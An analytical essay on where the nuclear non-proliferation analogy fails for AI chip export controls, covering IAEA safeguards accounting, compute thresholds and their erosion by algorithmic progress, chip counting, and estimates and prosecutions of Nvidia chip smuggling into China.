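# Where the nuclear analogy fails for AI chips: divisibility, remote access, copyable outputs and fast depreciation

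## What is being compared: nuclear materials and AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China, and people who write about such restrictions often compare them with nuclear controls. They liken chips to the plutonium and enriched uranium in an atomic bomb, because in both cases the product can't be made without the input, so whoever controls the input has some control over the product. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), people in AI governance typically apply "non-proliferation", a term from nuclear policy, to chips, for instance through export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adopts the researcher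 Haydn Belfield's description of the American rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

Critics answer that chips are unsuited to nuclear-style control. Computing capacity, or compute, comes in any quantity, and users can access it from another country. Its outputs are files that anyone who holds them can copy, and the hardware loses value within years. Each objection also makes a claim, usually unstated, about nuclear material, and that claim can be wrong even when the one about chips is right.

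### Fissile material and the rules around it

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. An isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split its nuclei. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 among the examples in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). When a nucleus splits, it releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactors keep this chain reaction at a steady rate, while bombs let it grow uncontrolled. Both need at least a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain the reaction in a given arrangement.

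The two main bomb materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, have to be manufactured. Mined uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, nowadays mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The IAEA classes uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 as low enriched and anything at or above that level as high enriched. It calls high enriched uranium "direct use" material because a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside reactors when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and then decays twice. An operator who wants the plutonium has to separate it from the rest of the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

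Inspectors grade nuclear material by how quickly it could be made into a weapon. Assuming a state has already built and tested the facilities it needs, the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components would take 7 to 10 days. It estimates one to three months if the same material is in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium.

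Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency was founded in 1957 and grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech (Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, 2023). From the start, it has both promoted and monitored civil nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Inspectors compare an operator's records with what they find on site, fix seals, review surveillance records and take samples. They plan this work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material for which they cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb.

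Reactors and nuclear fuel are sold on conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The main exporters coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of governments. The United States also has agreements with nearly 50 countries, which *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes as nuclear fuel in return for a promise not to enrich. This oversimplifies, since Japan has such an agreement and its own enrichment plant, but customers do generally accept limits on their nuclear activities in return for the technology.

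### Chips, training and weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs data such as text through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development. The amount of computing depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes through the data.

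Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Running one copy takes far less computing than training did, but a company that serves millions of users runs many copies at once. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Three units turn up constantly in this field. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP, while the speed of a chip is a rate, in FLOP per second, and confusing the two is a common mistake. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and runs them flat out for ten days, which is 864,000 seconds. The total is

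1,000 × 10^15 × 864,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

(Real runs fall short of this, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.)

Data centers contain different kinds of chips, so analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. The H100 is a data-center chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Two thousand chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 1,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is only as good as the speed comparison behind it, which usually leaves out memory and the links between chips.

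American export rules use a third measure, total processing performance or TPP. It multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 16,000. Bit length is included because chips process shorter numbers faster, and without it the same chip would look about twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. Officials can sum TPP over a shipment or a whole data center. The export rules set thresholds with measures of this kind, and a chip above the threshold needs a licence for restricted destinations.

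### Why the comparison attracts people

*Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, a 2023 forum post, makes the simplest version of the argument, calling parallel processors "the enriched uranium of AI". (SIMD processors apply one instruction to many numbers at the same time, which training a model requires.) The post starts from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and says research took less than 10 percent of the budget. It argues that the physics was never the hard part and that nobody can police it, because if 99 percent of physicists refuse to help, the remaining 1 percent are enough to design a bomb. But making fissile material took an industry about as large as car manufacturing at the time, and a blockage anywhere in its supply chain could stop it. The post makes the same argument about AI, saying that controlling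 researchers is hopeless because the basic design of a language model is public and short, while the chips come out of the most complicated manufacturing process in history.

The post gives no source for its budget figure and makes AI research look much simpler than it is. But its main point, that governments can control a factory more easily than an idea, is also central to the academic case. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, base that case on four properties of compute. Officials can detect it, because large AI projects need thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. Sellers can withhold it because it is physical, regulators can count it, and very few firms make it. Supply may be even more concentrated for chips than for nuclear materials and equipment. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear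 Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of the advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML.

Sources differ on which part of the nuclear system a chip corresponds to. The forum post equates chips with enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues instead compare chips to centrifuges and data centers to enrichment plants, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium. On that reading, the closest thing to enriched uranium is the trained model. The choice of mapping matters for all four claimed differences. A reactor uses up, or at least changes, its uranium, whereas a centrifuge is durable equipment that can work for different customers from month to month. If chips are like centrifuges, it is unsurprising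 that companies rent them out and that they wear out, and chip controls are best compared with controls on enrichment technology. Much of the argument over the analogy confuses the two mappings.

The same paper describes limits to the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so border detectors cannot find them, and inspectors have no equivalent for chips of the instruments that identify uranium. A capable model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. The paper cautions that the nuclear regime grew over decades in response to crises and ended up as a patchwork. It describes the absence of nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years as encouraging, but notes that North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illicit networks.

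### Who draws the analogy, and for what

Politicians and company heads have mostly drawn the analogy with nuclear institutions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an agency like the one that regulates American nuclear plants. Researchers use the analogy in more varied ways. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history or policy to give advice on AI, and kept 43 pieces. She left out work that invokes the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, so the sample covers serious use and doesn't show how often the comparison appears in speeches.

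Hatz sorts nuclear analogies for AI by the problem they address. Some go back to the years around 1945, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible and argued over secrecy and international control. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research quiet and found limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not count on a long secret lead. Other analogies concern strategy between rival powers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any one state from racing to dominance. A large group concerns the design of international institutions, where the IAEA is both the most common model and the most common target of criticism. A newer group draws on ordinary reactor safety, including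 licensing, incident reports and liability for accidents, and does not concern proliferation.

Chips enter the nuclear analogy in two places, supply restrictions and inspections. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which copies the Atoms for Peace bargain, participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and together restrict supplies to states that stay outside. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* points out that Eisenhower's original laid the groundwork for today's nuclear institutions, which is a large part of its appeal as a template. Mauricio Baker, who studied how nuclear arms treaties check compliance, concluded that the difficulties of doing this for AI might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware. According to Hatz, researchers turned to chips partly because software was too hard to inspect. They had considered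 inspecting AI the way the IAEA inspects reactors, but found that software changes too fast and leaves too little to measure, so they moved to the one input they could count.

Hatz finds that authors who use the nuclear analogy seldom want to copy a nuclear policy outright. They borrow vocabulary such as deterrence and stability, draw warnings from nuclear failures, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that such plans can get a hearing. She argues that the two technologies need not be very similar for these uses. Controls on chips require a closer match, because a licence rule or an inspection scheme has to work on the actual object and can fail where chips differ from nuclear materials.

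### Two general critiques

Klyman and Piliero published their critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2024. They accept the important similarity described above, that both technologies need finite physical inputs and few actors have them. They put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI compute at more than two thirds. "But this is where the important similarities end," they write. The other text is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. It opens with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, citing the IAEA as an example for AI, then rejects the comparison on the grounds of generality, excludability and the shape of the strategic payoff.

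Both critiques point out that nuclear technology has a few uses while AI has uses in every sector. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear policy can rely on a clear line between peaceful and military activity, because power plants need neither bomb-grade uranium nor separated plutonium, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is. They say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but mixed oxide, a reactor fuel listed in the IAEA glossary, recycles plutonium from spent fuel, and the treaty system leaves room for states to use nuclear material in naval propulsion. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why inspectors spend time there. Inspectors can, however, measure the percentage of uranium-235, and nobody has an equivalent measurement that separates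 a harmless model from a harmful one. AI's generality does not make chips harder to count or withhold, but it gives a country that is refused them much stronger reasons to smuggle, rent or build them. A country that cannot get centrifuges can still buy reactor fuel, while one that cannot get AI chips gives up commercial uses across its economy.

Excludability is the extent to which someone can keep others from having a thing. Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel on nuclear materials, which works only as long as its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They say AI has no such input. They concede that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia each dominate their step of the chip supply chain, but reply that Nvidia chips are reportedly smuggled into China on a large scale, that Chinese firms may catch up, and that better algorithms extract more from less hardware.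 They call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals" and speak of finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the scarce thing in the nuclear case is the production plant, as it is for chips. Smuggling does not separate the two cases either, since nuclear technology also leaked. Their evidence supports the claim that chips are excludable for a limited time and with some leakage. They more or less say so when they write that export controls give the controlling country a window before competitors catch up. Calling chips excludable leaves open how long that window is and whether it justifies the controls.

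Klyman and Piliero argue that the problem lies in the finished models. Moving reactors, fuel and scientists across a border is conspicuous, but a released model can spread unseen. A small amount of cheap additional training can remove its safety restrictions. Private firms produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, so negotiations cannot be limited to a small group of states. They conclude that policymakers should concentrate on norms of behaviour, modelled on agreements about conduct at sea or in space. But they also say that compute is the one part of AI that governments can control, so they give chip controls qualified support while expecting them to achieve little.

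The remaining argument, and the most interesting of the three for chips, is that nuclear weapons have binary value while AI has continuous value. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and Kahn and Horowitz observe that even the oldest and crudest bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is useful by degrees, like combustion engines or electricity. If they are right, a control regime has no single event to prevent and can only affect how far behind a rival is. They allow one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead, though they regard that idea as ambiguous and unproven. The contrast is sharpest for a first bomb. After that, the number and quality of a state's weapons also matter, and both have been subjects of arms control treaties for decades. But non-proliferation tries to prevent the first bomb, which is why an inspectorate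 can build its whole system around the material for one device.

Neither text covers renting chips across borders or chips getting old, and they address divisibility only indirectly, through the argument that value comes by degrees. The four differences that bear directly on hardware controls still need to be stated as claims that evidence could support or weaken.

### Four propositions

1. *Compute has no dangerous minimum.* A bomb needs a certain mass of fissile material, while any number of chips does some useful work and one group of chips can replace another, so inspectors have no quantity at which to raise an alarm. Divisibility alone cannot be the difference, because fissile material is divisible too: the IAEA has a term, protracted diversion, for a state that takes small amounts until they add up to a bomb's worth. The proposition gains support if dangerous capabilities arrive smoothly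 as compute grows, and if developers can train a model on small, scattered groups of chips at little extra cost. It fails if the capabilities that governments worry about need very large totals and scattering the chips is expensive.

2. *Export controls on hardware miss people who use chips remotely.* A customer in one country can rent chips in another, and no chip crosses a border. Nuclear services also have foreign customers, who pay plants abroad to enrich their uranium, but the product then has to travel back as a physical shipment. Two kinds of evidence would decide this one: how much computing restricted users actually rent abroad, and how well the companies that own the data centers can tell who their customers are and what they are running.

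3. *The output escapes even if the input does not.* A kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place and goes into one device. Weights are files, and a thief or a public release can multiply them at almost no cost. This would make chip controls nearly pointless if a copied model were worth as much as the ability to train one. It would matter much less if running the copies at scale also takes controlled chips, or if models go out of date so quickly that a copy is soon worth little.

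4. *Chips lose their value too fast for controls modelled on long-lived material.* Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 last for many thousands of years. (Not everything in the inspectors' ledgers does: plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, and they have to allow for its decay.) Resale prices, failure rates and the speed of newer chips can show how fast AI hardware declines. What follows from the decline is less clear. A buyer whose chips are obsolete in a few years has to come back to the supplier, which gives the supplier leverage, while a threshold written for this year's best chip may soon be catching ordinary ones.

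## Whether compute has a dangerous minimum, and what can be counted

### Critical mass and significant quantities

A neutron released inside a piece of fissile material either hits another nucleus or escapes through the surface. If the radius of a solid sphere doubles, its volume, where the collisions happen, grows eightfold, while its surface grows only fourfold, so a bigger sphere keeps a larger share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, each fission causes an average of one more, and below it the reaction dies out. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kg and one of plutonium-239 at about 10 kg. A shell that reflects neutrons back in, or compression, which packs the nuclei closer together, greatly lowers both figures, but every design still has some minimum.

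Inspectors plan around a different number, the significant quantity, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains that much uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20 percent. For low enriched uranium the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. The agency warns against confusing these amounts with critical masses, because they allow for what a bomb-maker would lose while converting and shaping the metal. At a given plant, inspectors must check enough to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during the accounting period. They must also check often enough during that period to rule out an abrupt removal of that much.

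A bomb can be made with less material than the IAEA's significant quantity, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. If the IAEA adopted that figure, Moore writes, it would have to inspect plutonium sites about twice as often, which an underfunded agency can't easily afford, so the number has become a political matter. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for dividing the IAEA's values for plutonium and high enriched uranium by about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg, according to a paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The IAEA has kept its uranium values since its first safeguards glossary in 1980.

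The 20 percent line between low and high enriched uranium is partly a convention as well. Weapons-grade uranium is typically at least 90 percent uranium-235, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, a bomb-maker with enough material and expertise could potentially use anything above 20 percent. So officials chose the nuclear thresholds, and critics think they chose badly, but both sides agree that below some amount of material there can be no nuclear explosion.

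### Trading chips for time

Compute thresholds do not mark a minimum comparable to a critical mass. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but a developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 gets only a slightly worse model. Researchers have repeatedly found that a language model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Success at a particular task can rise more suddenly, which is the closest compute comes to having a critical mass, but the amount of compute at which this happens differs from task to task, and nobody can reliably predict it.

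A threshold in FLOP doesn't translate into a number of chips either. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Assume that a training run gets 40 percent of that in practice. One chip then does

0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 H100-days.

A developer can reach the threshold with 2,900 chips running for 100 days or 290 chips running for 1,000 days. It could also use 29,000 chips for ten days, if it could keep that many busy on one model. An inspector who finds 290 chips therefore learns very little from the number, because they could be a university's computing center or a training run in its early months that will eventually cross the threshold.

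Enrichment plants allow the same trade-off. Half as many centrifuges take twice as long to produce a bomb's worth of uranium, so no particular number of centrifuges marks the point of danger. Negotiators instead calculate how long a country would need to produce enough for a weapon. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped both the number of centrifuges that could enrich uranium, at about 5,000, and the stock of enriched uranium, so that Iran would have needed about a year to make enough for one weapon. This calculation is possible because a weapon requires a fixed quantity of material. An analyst can also calculate how many days a given data center needs to perform 10^25 FLOP, but legislators chose that figure, and reaching it doesn't give anyone a weapon. If chips correspond to centrifuges, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, the analogy still lacks a "significant quantity" for what chips produce,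 comparable to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

The thousand-day option is also worse than it looks, because training methods improve in the meantime. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. A developer with 290 chips who starts today finishes on day 1,000. One who waits a year needs only 145,000 H100-days, which takes 500 days on the same chips, and finishes on day 865, more than four months earlier. Actual progress may be faster or slower, and the developer needs access to the better methods, but such progress makes long runs less attractive. Training for longer is therefore quite a good substitute for having more chips when the run takes months, but a rather poor one when it takes several years.

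### A threshold that moves

The same progress weakens any fixed limit. If the compute needed halves every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^24 three years later, or about 360 H100s running for 100 days. Regulators who leave the limit unchanged will miss the smaller run, but lowering it to match will cover other runs of that size, many of them by developers they never meant to supervise. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that a compute threshold would ideally be updated as algorithms become more efficient, so that it still covers high-risk development. He doesn't say who would choose the new value or on what evidence.

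*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) compares compute with the IAEA's significant quantities, which are measured in kilograms, and argues that a significant quantity in compute "will always be a moving target". It concludes that export controls may soon become outdated for the same reason. The first claim seems right, but the second depends on what the controls are for. If a government wants to keep everyone below some absolute level of capability, more efficient algorithms will eventually defeat the controls. If it wants to stay ahead of a rival, the effect of better algorithms is much less clear, because the side with more chips can use them too. With methods that both sides know, a country with five times the compute can still train on five times as much. Its advantage would change if only one side had the efficiency gains, or if extra compute stopped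 helping much beyond some point.

Nuclear material has a mild version of this problem, since a skilled designer needs less plutonium than a clumsy one. This may explain the gap between the IAEA's 8 kg and the Energy Department's 4 kg. But physics sets a minimum that design skill cannot reduce. The critics' factor of eight is a dispute over where to set a threshold that has not changed for decades. At the assumed rate of progress, a compute threshold would become wrong by the same factor after three years.

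Compute has no dangerous minimum in the sense that plutonium does. There may be practical minimums for particular purposes, which depend on how fast somebody needs a result and on the cost of training on chips in different buildings. These minimums change, so a government has to re-estimate them every year or so.

### Weighing plutonium

The evidence on nuclear material is surprisingly unfavourable to the claim that it can be counted and chips can't. People who accept the points above sometimes also make this claim.

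The IAEA divides nuclear sites into accounting zones called material balance areas. For each one, the operator takes the stock at the start of the period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (starting stock + increases − decreases) − ending stock.

When material comes as separate items, such as the sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, the discrepancy between the records and the material present should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. The IAEA expects some discrepancy at plants that handle liquids, powders or gas, because operators have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and every measurement has an error. Some of the material may also be stuck in the equipment. The IAEA gives the example of a drum whose shipper declares 100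 kg of uranium oxide and whose receiver measures 95 kg.

The agency publishes the errors it considers achievable, given as standard deviations and based on operating experience from the 1970s. They are 0.2 percent for an enrichment plant, 0.5 percent for a plant making plutonium fuel, 1 percent for one that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 percent for a store of nuclear waste. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do, 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Such a plant could easily show a discrepancy of ten bombs' worth even if no plutonium had been diverted.

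Closing the books every month brings the expected error for each month down to about 7 kg, just under one significant quantity. That helps against a sudden theft. It helps less against protracted diversion, in which somebody takes a little at a time, because the monthly errors accumulate. If they are independent of one another, they add up to about 23 kg over the year, nearly three significant quantities, and if a badly calibrated instrument pushes every month's figure the same way they add up to much more. This is one reason why inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. (The error figures describe what accounting can detect alone, so they are not an estimate of how much plutonium has gone missing.)

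Nuclear material is also fungible. A kilogram of uranium-235 from one supplier works as well as a kilogram from another, and once a plant has blended them nobody can tell them apart. Countries such as Australia nonetheless sell uranium on condition that the buyer uses it peacefully and doesn't pass it on without consent. The industry tracks these conditions through accounting, assigning them to the blended material in proportion to what each supplier put in. Similarly, where an IAEA agreement covers only specified items, a state can move safeguards from one quantity of material to another with the agency's consent, if the substitute meets set criteria of quantity and quality. These systems record how many kilograms a country holds under a given obligation, but not which kilograms they are.

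### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material. Each has a serial number and can't be poured into another container, so the chips in a room can be counted exactly. In the IAEA's scheme, a data center would be an item facility, where the count should match the records with no discrepancy.

The disputed case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what such a balance looks like. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research institute that tracks AI hardware, treats the 50,000 missing processors as possible diversion to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. But chips can be counted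 one by one, so their owner can't attribute the gap to measurement error, as a plutonium plant could.

The accuracy of a count depends on what it includes. Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and found that the earlier non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, and Baker knows of no major failure since. Most states must declare their nuclear material, but no treaty requires anyone to declare AI chips, so after a chip has changed hands a few times, perhaps only its owner knows where it is. Governments could close this gap with registers or location checks, since it comes from the rules and has little to do with the chips themselves.

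A chip register would also need a lower limit, which is hard to set because compute is divisible. Baker estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, assuming that ordinary commercial chips can't be used to get around the rules. If enough lesser chips can do the work of the listed ones, even a perfect count of the listed chips misses part of the total compute.

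The use of chips is hard to count. The IAEA distinguishes diversion, which is the removal of material from its permitted purpose, from misuse. Misuse, a term from agreements covering specified items, includes using a safeguarded facility for a forbidden purpose, such as putting undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium. With chips, misuse is the bigger problem because the owner doesn't have to remove anything. A data center can train a model for drug research and then a forbidden one, and at the end of the year every chip will still be in its rack with the right serial number.

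Inspectors can estimate how much plutonium formed in a reactor from records of how much heat it produced, and they can measure the fuel afterwards. A power meter at a data center could similarly set a rough upper limit on how much computing took place, but it would give almost no information about what the computing was for. An H100 that has spent a year on a dangerous model is physically much like one that has spent it on advertising. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis for a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government can't know how China is using its compute without some scheme that requires sellers to know their customers.

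### Recorded trafficking in nuclear material

Chips may be easy to count, but many more of them go missing than nuclear materials do. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the IAEA's database recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Only 14 percent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, while 60 percent involved other radioactive material, the kind that hospitals and factories use. The agency judged that 359 incidents, nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved only grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

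Very few cases have involved actual bomb material. The IAEA (2019) listed twelve confirmed incidents with high enriched uranium and two with plutonium from 1993 to 2018, not counting neutron sources and smoke detectors that contain plutonium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counts nearly 20 known cases of unauthorized possession, which together involved almost 20 kg of material, 98 percent of it high enriched uranium. No single case involved enough for a bomb. Even combined, the uranium is less than one significant quantity, and the plutonium, about 0.4 kg, is a twentieth of one.

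The record is incomplete because states report voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA says that nobody knows how many sales succeeded. If the authorities had caught only a quarter of the material, the true total would be about 80 kg, or three significant quantities of uranium, spread over three decades and many sellers. That would be alarming, but it would still be a tiny quantity of goods.

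The database also leaves out the trade that contributed most to proliferation. A network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea until governments exposed it in the early 2000s. If chips are like centrifuges, then chip smuggling is comparable to Khan's sales, and the nuclear record is much less reassuring.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

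Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. It covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese customers use abroad.

To get there, Epoch made two estimates of the same quantity. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The result was about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two, with more weight on the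 first, produced the published figure. (The combined median is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails.)

The first estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much of the diversion outsiders have detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for 10 to 80 percent. The estimate also depends on two cases, the Supermicro prosecution (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), which together make up nearly 90 percent of the total in Epoch's list. If the missing Megaspeed processors turned up in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total from alleged cases would drop by more than a third.

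Two earlier estimates came out lower. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, worked from press reports and shop listings. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Its estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk then extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch converted all three sets of numbers to H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

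| Smuggled in | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no separate estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's estimate is higher than the others mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer, faster models, so a similar number of chips provides more compute. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method and many of its assumptions for the grey-market half of its own estimate.

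Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. According to customs records compared in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling. The IAEA makes the same kind of comparison when it matches one state's reported shipments of nuclear material against another's reported receipts. A mismatch in trade figures is weaker evidence than a nuclear mismatch would be, because two countries' figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, such as how they record goods that pass through a third country.

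### The 2026 prosecutions

The courts have established much less than the estimates imply. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One of the three, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, was still a fugitive when Fortune (2026) reported the charges. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). In October the third defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

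Supermicro is not a defendant. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by the company's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, and that a trial involving the co-founder is due in 2027.

The size of this case is uncertain. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, though Epoch reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Prosecutors also allege that when a Commerce Department officer inspected what were supposed to be the stored servers, the real ones had already gone to China. Chips may be countable, but an inspector has to confirm that each one matches the records. Nuclear inspectors have to do the same with fuel assemblies, and can use radiation measurements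 to help.

A second case from the same month involved 750 servers worth about $170 million and led to three arrests, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British security institute BISI. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted five Justice Department prosecutions by the start of December. Some of the smaller cases in Epoch's list are better established than the large ones. In one smaller case, a plea agreement supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China.

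### How much leakage matters

If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents sat in one place and ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would complete the 10^25 FLOP training run from the worked example in about ten and a half hours. They are in fact dispersed, and many changed hands in batches of dozens or hundreds. Still, by Epoch's median estimate, China received enough smuggled hardware for hundreds of such runs a year, while all the seized bomb material on NTI's list adds up to less than one significant quantity.

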